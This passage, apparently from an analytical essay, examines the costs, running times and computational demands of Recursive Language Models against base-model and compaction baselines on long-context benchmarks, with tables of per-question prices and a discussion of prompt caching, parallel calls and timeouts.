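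The RLM can skip less of the text on OOLONG, because most of the questions depend on nearly every line. GPT-5-mini could read an OOLONG input once for about three cents, but the RLM cost $0.43 on average. Most of the money must therefore have gone on output (including the models' reasoning), GPT-5's own rounds, or rereading the text.

### The price of an 11-million-token window

Zhang and colleagues also compare the RLM with a hypothetical GPT-5-mini that could read an entire BrowseComp-Plus input at once. They multiply 6 to 11 million tokens by $0.25 per million to get an estimated cost of $1.50 to $2.75 per question, compared with $0.99 for the RLM.

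The RLM's root model was GPT-5, so GPT-5's price is at least as natural a comparison. It is five times higher, which raises the estimate to between $7.50 and $13.75 and would make the RLM 8 to 14 times cheaper, rather than 1.5 to 3 times. The OOLONG results are a rough check on GPT-5's price. There, $0.14 for 131,000 tokens works out to $1.07 per million, a little below the list price, perhaps because the token count comes from a different model's tokenizer.

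| Model | Price per million input tokens | 6 million tokens | 11 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $1.50 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $7.50 | $13.75 |
| GPT-5-mini, reused text | $0.025 | $0.15 | $0.28 |
| GPT-5, reused text | $0.125 | $0.75 | $1.38 |

The calculation leaves out output tokens. It also assumes that the price per token is the same at any length, which is doubtful. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly Nvidia H100 chips could generate text with three open-weight models. Generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. With longer texts, the chips store more intermediate results for each request and read them back for every new token, so they can serve fewer requests at once.

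Customers often don't notice this difference because providers charge a flat price per token, up to a limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, accepts 1.05 million tokens, but its standard price covers only the first 272,000. An 11-million-token window would probably cost more per token than GPT-5 did, which would make the RLM compare even more favorably on cost.

#### Reusing text the model has already read

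The bottom two rows of the table involve prompt caching. When several requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can keep the intermediate results from the first request and charge much less for that text in later ones. Belcak and colleagues give GPT-5.6 Sol's prices as $4 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones. GPT-5 had the same ten-to-one ratio.

If someone asked several questions about one collection of 8.5 million tokens, the midpoint of the BrowseComp-Plus range, the imaginary GPT-5-mini would cost $2.13 for the first question and $0.21 for each later one. Its average cost per question would fall below the RLM's $0.99 by the third question. GPT-5 would cost $10.63 for the first question and $1.06 for each later one, so its average would always stay above the RLM's.

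Caching would not have helped on BrowseComp-Plus because each question came with its own 1,000 documents. On OOLONG, 25 questions share each text, so caching would cut the base model's average input cost by 86% if the questions came after the text and the cache lasted long enough. The published average of $0.14 is close to the full price, so the researchers don't seem to have received that discount, or counted it. With caching, the RLM's price on OOLONG could have been well over ten times the base model's.

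An RLM could also reuse work, for example by keeping its labels for the 3,182 lines and answering the other 24 questions with a few lines of code, but the tested version started a new session for every question. A system that saves its results would probably be cheaper than either method in the table for someone with many questions about one text.

### "Up to 3× cheaper" than compaction

According to Zhang and colleagues, RLMs are "up to 3× cheaper" than the summary agent because they can read the input selectively, while the summary agent reads all of it. The table compares the two on each benchmark.

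| Model | Benchmark | Compaction | RLM | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | $1.31 | $0.11 | RLM, by a factor of 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | $0.57 | $0.99 | Compaction, by 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | $0.13 | $0.43 | Compaction, by 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | $0.13 | $0.33 | Compaction, by 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | $1.26 | $0.92 | RLM, by 1.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | $8.98 | $0.84 | RLM, by 10.7 |
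| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | $0.15 | $0.61 | Compaction, by 4.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | $0.05 | $1.02 | Compaction, by 20.4 |

Compaction was cheaper in five of the eight cases. In the other three, the RLM was cheaper, but by much less or much more than threefold. The researchers make the claim while discussing a chart that pools every benchmark except BrowseComp-Plus, so the claim may refer to one point on that chart. With the GPT-5 averages pooled the same way, the RLM is about 2.2 times cheaper, and all of that saving comes from CodeQA.

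Compaction's average cost of $1.31 on CodeQA is puzzling. GPT-5-nano was supposed to write the summaries, and at its list price of $0.05 per million input tokens, it could read the largest repository for $0.21. Compaction also cost less than half as much on BrowseComp-Plus, where the inputs are longer. GPT-5 may have written some of the CodeQA summaries. If so, the RLM's largest saving with GPT-5 depends on an expensive choice of summariser.

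VentureBeat reported that the RLM was up to three times cheaper than compaction on BrowseComp-Plus, but the published table doesn't support this with either model. The RLM cost 74% more than compaction with GPT-5 and less than a tenth as much with Qwen3-Coder. Compaction with Qwen3-Coder cost $8.98 a question because the model had to summarise millions of tokens itself. GPT-5-nano could read the same amount for about $0.43, which is most of the $0.57 that compaction cost in the GPT-5 runs.

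Zhang and colleagues checked whether using the cheaper GPT-5-nano to write summaries had lowered compaction's score. On 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using GPT-5 instead gave comparable results. A sample that small would reveal only a large difference, but the check makes it less likely that a weak summariser explains much of the RLM's 20.8-point lead.

### A few expensive runs

The standard deviation of the RLM's cost is larger than the average on both BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG. Since costs can't be negative, a minority of runs must have cost several times the average. For example, if 47 OOLONG runs had cost $0.21 each and three had cost $3.80 each, the average would be $0.43 and the standard deviation $0.85, as in the table. Those three runs would account for more than half of the total cost.

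Medians are less sensitive than averages to unusually expensive runs. Across CodeQA, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, the median RLM run with GPT-5 was cheaper than the median base-model run. The RLM's average cost was still higher on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, and the average determines the total bill. At the published averages, 10,000 OOLONG questions would cost $4,300 with the RLM and $1,400 with the base model.

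The base model's price is also easier to predict than an RLM's, since it depends mainly on the length of the text. The same is true of compaction, whose price had a standard deviation of $0.10 on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with $1.22 for the RLM. An RLM's price depends on the program the root model writes and on when that model stops.

Some of the expensive runs may be failures. Qwen3-8B made more sub-calls on the tasks it got wrong than on those it got right. Stopping runs with many sub-calls early might save money without lowering the score much. But Qwen3-Coder's correct runs on OOLONG averaged about 500 sub-calls, so a low limit on sub-calls would also stop runs that would have succeeded.

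Zhang told VentureBeat that users would probably have to write their own "guardrails and logic" to control RLMs. The obvious guardrail is a spending limit, which software could apply after each round. The limit would also need to cover sub-calls, because one line of code in a loop can start thousands of them before the root model's next turn.

### Running time

The original RLM made its sub-calls one after another. In the OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder sent the lines to sub-calls in eight batches, which took 77 seconds, or nearly 10 seconds each on average. If the code had sent all eight at once, the step could have taken little longer than the slowest batch. The price would have been the same because the models would have processed the same tokens.

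Zhang and colleagues say the slowest 5% of runs took extremely long, mainly because the model calls ran one at a time. They warn that running times also depend on the computer and on delays at the provider, so their measurements describe this implementation more than the method. The baselines also made their calls one at a time, but a base model makes only one call.

Wang recorded similar delays. DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds on S-NIAH by itself, 89.3 seconds as an RLM at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use fell from about 25,200 tokens at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, even though the time nearly quadrupled. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early or got stuck in loops. One OOLONG run at depth 2 took more than 12 minutes to generate 11,715 tokens.

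#### Parallel calls

Parallel calls are the most direct way to reduce running time, and later software supports them. For their LongCoT-mini experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the RLM from Prime Intellect with a function that sends requests in batches. In their hints, they told the root model to divide each problem into steps, then send out every step whose inputs were ready. The running time then depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, not on the total number of steps.

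Labelling lines suits parallel calls because no label depends on another. A search for a series of linked facts benefits less, since the second search may need the result of the first. The root model's rounds also have to run in order because each piece of code depends on the output of the last.

#### Time limits

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a timeout to stop the rare very long runs. Alizadeh and colleagues limited each step to 600 seconds and each run to 30 steps. A run could still last five hours, so these limits mainly protect against programs that hang.

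A faster method is not necessarily cheaper. A comparison of RLMs with SRLM measured cost in wall-clock time, the time between question and answer, and found that SRLM without sub-calls was both more accurate and faster than the RLM. However, a customer who paid by the token would still pay for all eight of SRLM's parallel attempts.

#### Training

Training the root model can reduce both running time and price. After Qwen3-8B was trained as a root model, its average price as an RLM fell from $0.19 to $0.04 on OOLONG and from $0.03 to $0.01 on BrowseComp-Plus, and its scores rose on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower costs to better decisions and fewer mistakes, and report that its runs also became faster. A model that writes working code in fewer attempts and recognises when it has finished uses fewer tokens without any change to the scaffold.

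### Computation

The amount of computation in a model call is usually measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. Part of this work is attention, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. Reading *N* tokens in one go takes about *N*²/2 comparisons. Splitting the text into *m* equal pieces and reading each separately takes only:

*m* × (*N*/*m*)²/2 = *N*²/(2*m*)

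Splitting an OOLONG input of 3,182 lines into 32 batches of about 100 lines would reduce the comparisons between tokens by a factor of 32. The total saving would be smaller, because much of a model's other work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens and isn't reduced by the split. Each batch also needs its own copy of the instructions, and the model has to write 3,182 labels that a model reading the whole input directly wouldn't necessarily produce.

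Recursion can also reduce the computation needed to generate text. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) analyses this theoretically for a system other than an RLM, in which a model pauses one task to work on a smaller one in a fresh context. Each new token has to attend only to the active context, so the attention computation per token falls by the ratio of the total context to the active part. For example, if the paused and current tasks held 120,000 tokens in total and the current one held 10,000, each new token would take a twelfth of the attention computation.

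Belcak and colleagues tested an agent that resembles an RLM without sub-calls. They put long inputs in files, let the agent read selected parts with ordinary commands, and used compaction to keep its context small. Across seven long-input benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher in this setup than when it received the full text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. The estimated savings were 6.5- to 55-fold with Opus 4.5 and 4.4- to 233-fold with GPT-5.6 Sol.

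Those savings are not what a customer would have paid. Belcak and colleagues assumed that providers would charge less for models with shorter windows, in line with the serving costs they had measured. For a window of *W* tokens and a normal maximum of *M*, their estimated price is:

price = full price × [0.2 + 0.8 × (*W* − 16,000) / (*M* − 16,000)]

At 16,000 tokens, this gives a fifth of the normal price, so up to a factor of five in the estimated savings comes from a discount that providers don't offer.

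On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to 16,000 tokens raised the cost at actual prices from $168 to $203, because the agent had to write more and re-read more new text. With the assumed discount, the same run would have cost an estimated $41. Short contexts can therefore greatly reduce a provider's computing while costing the customer more, at least as long as prices per token stay flat.
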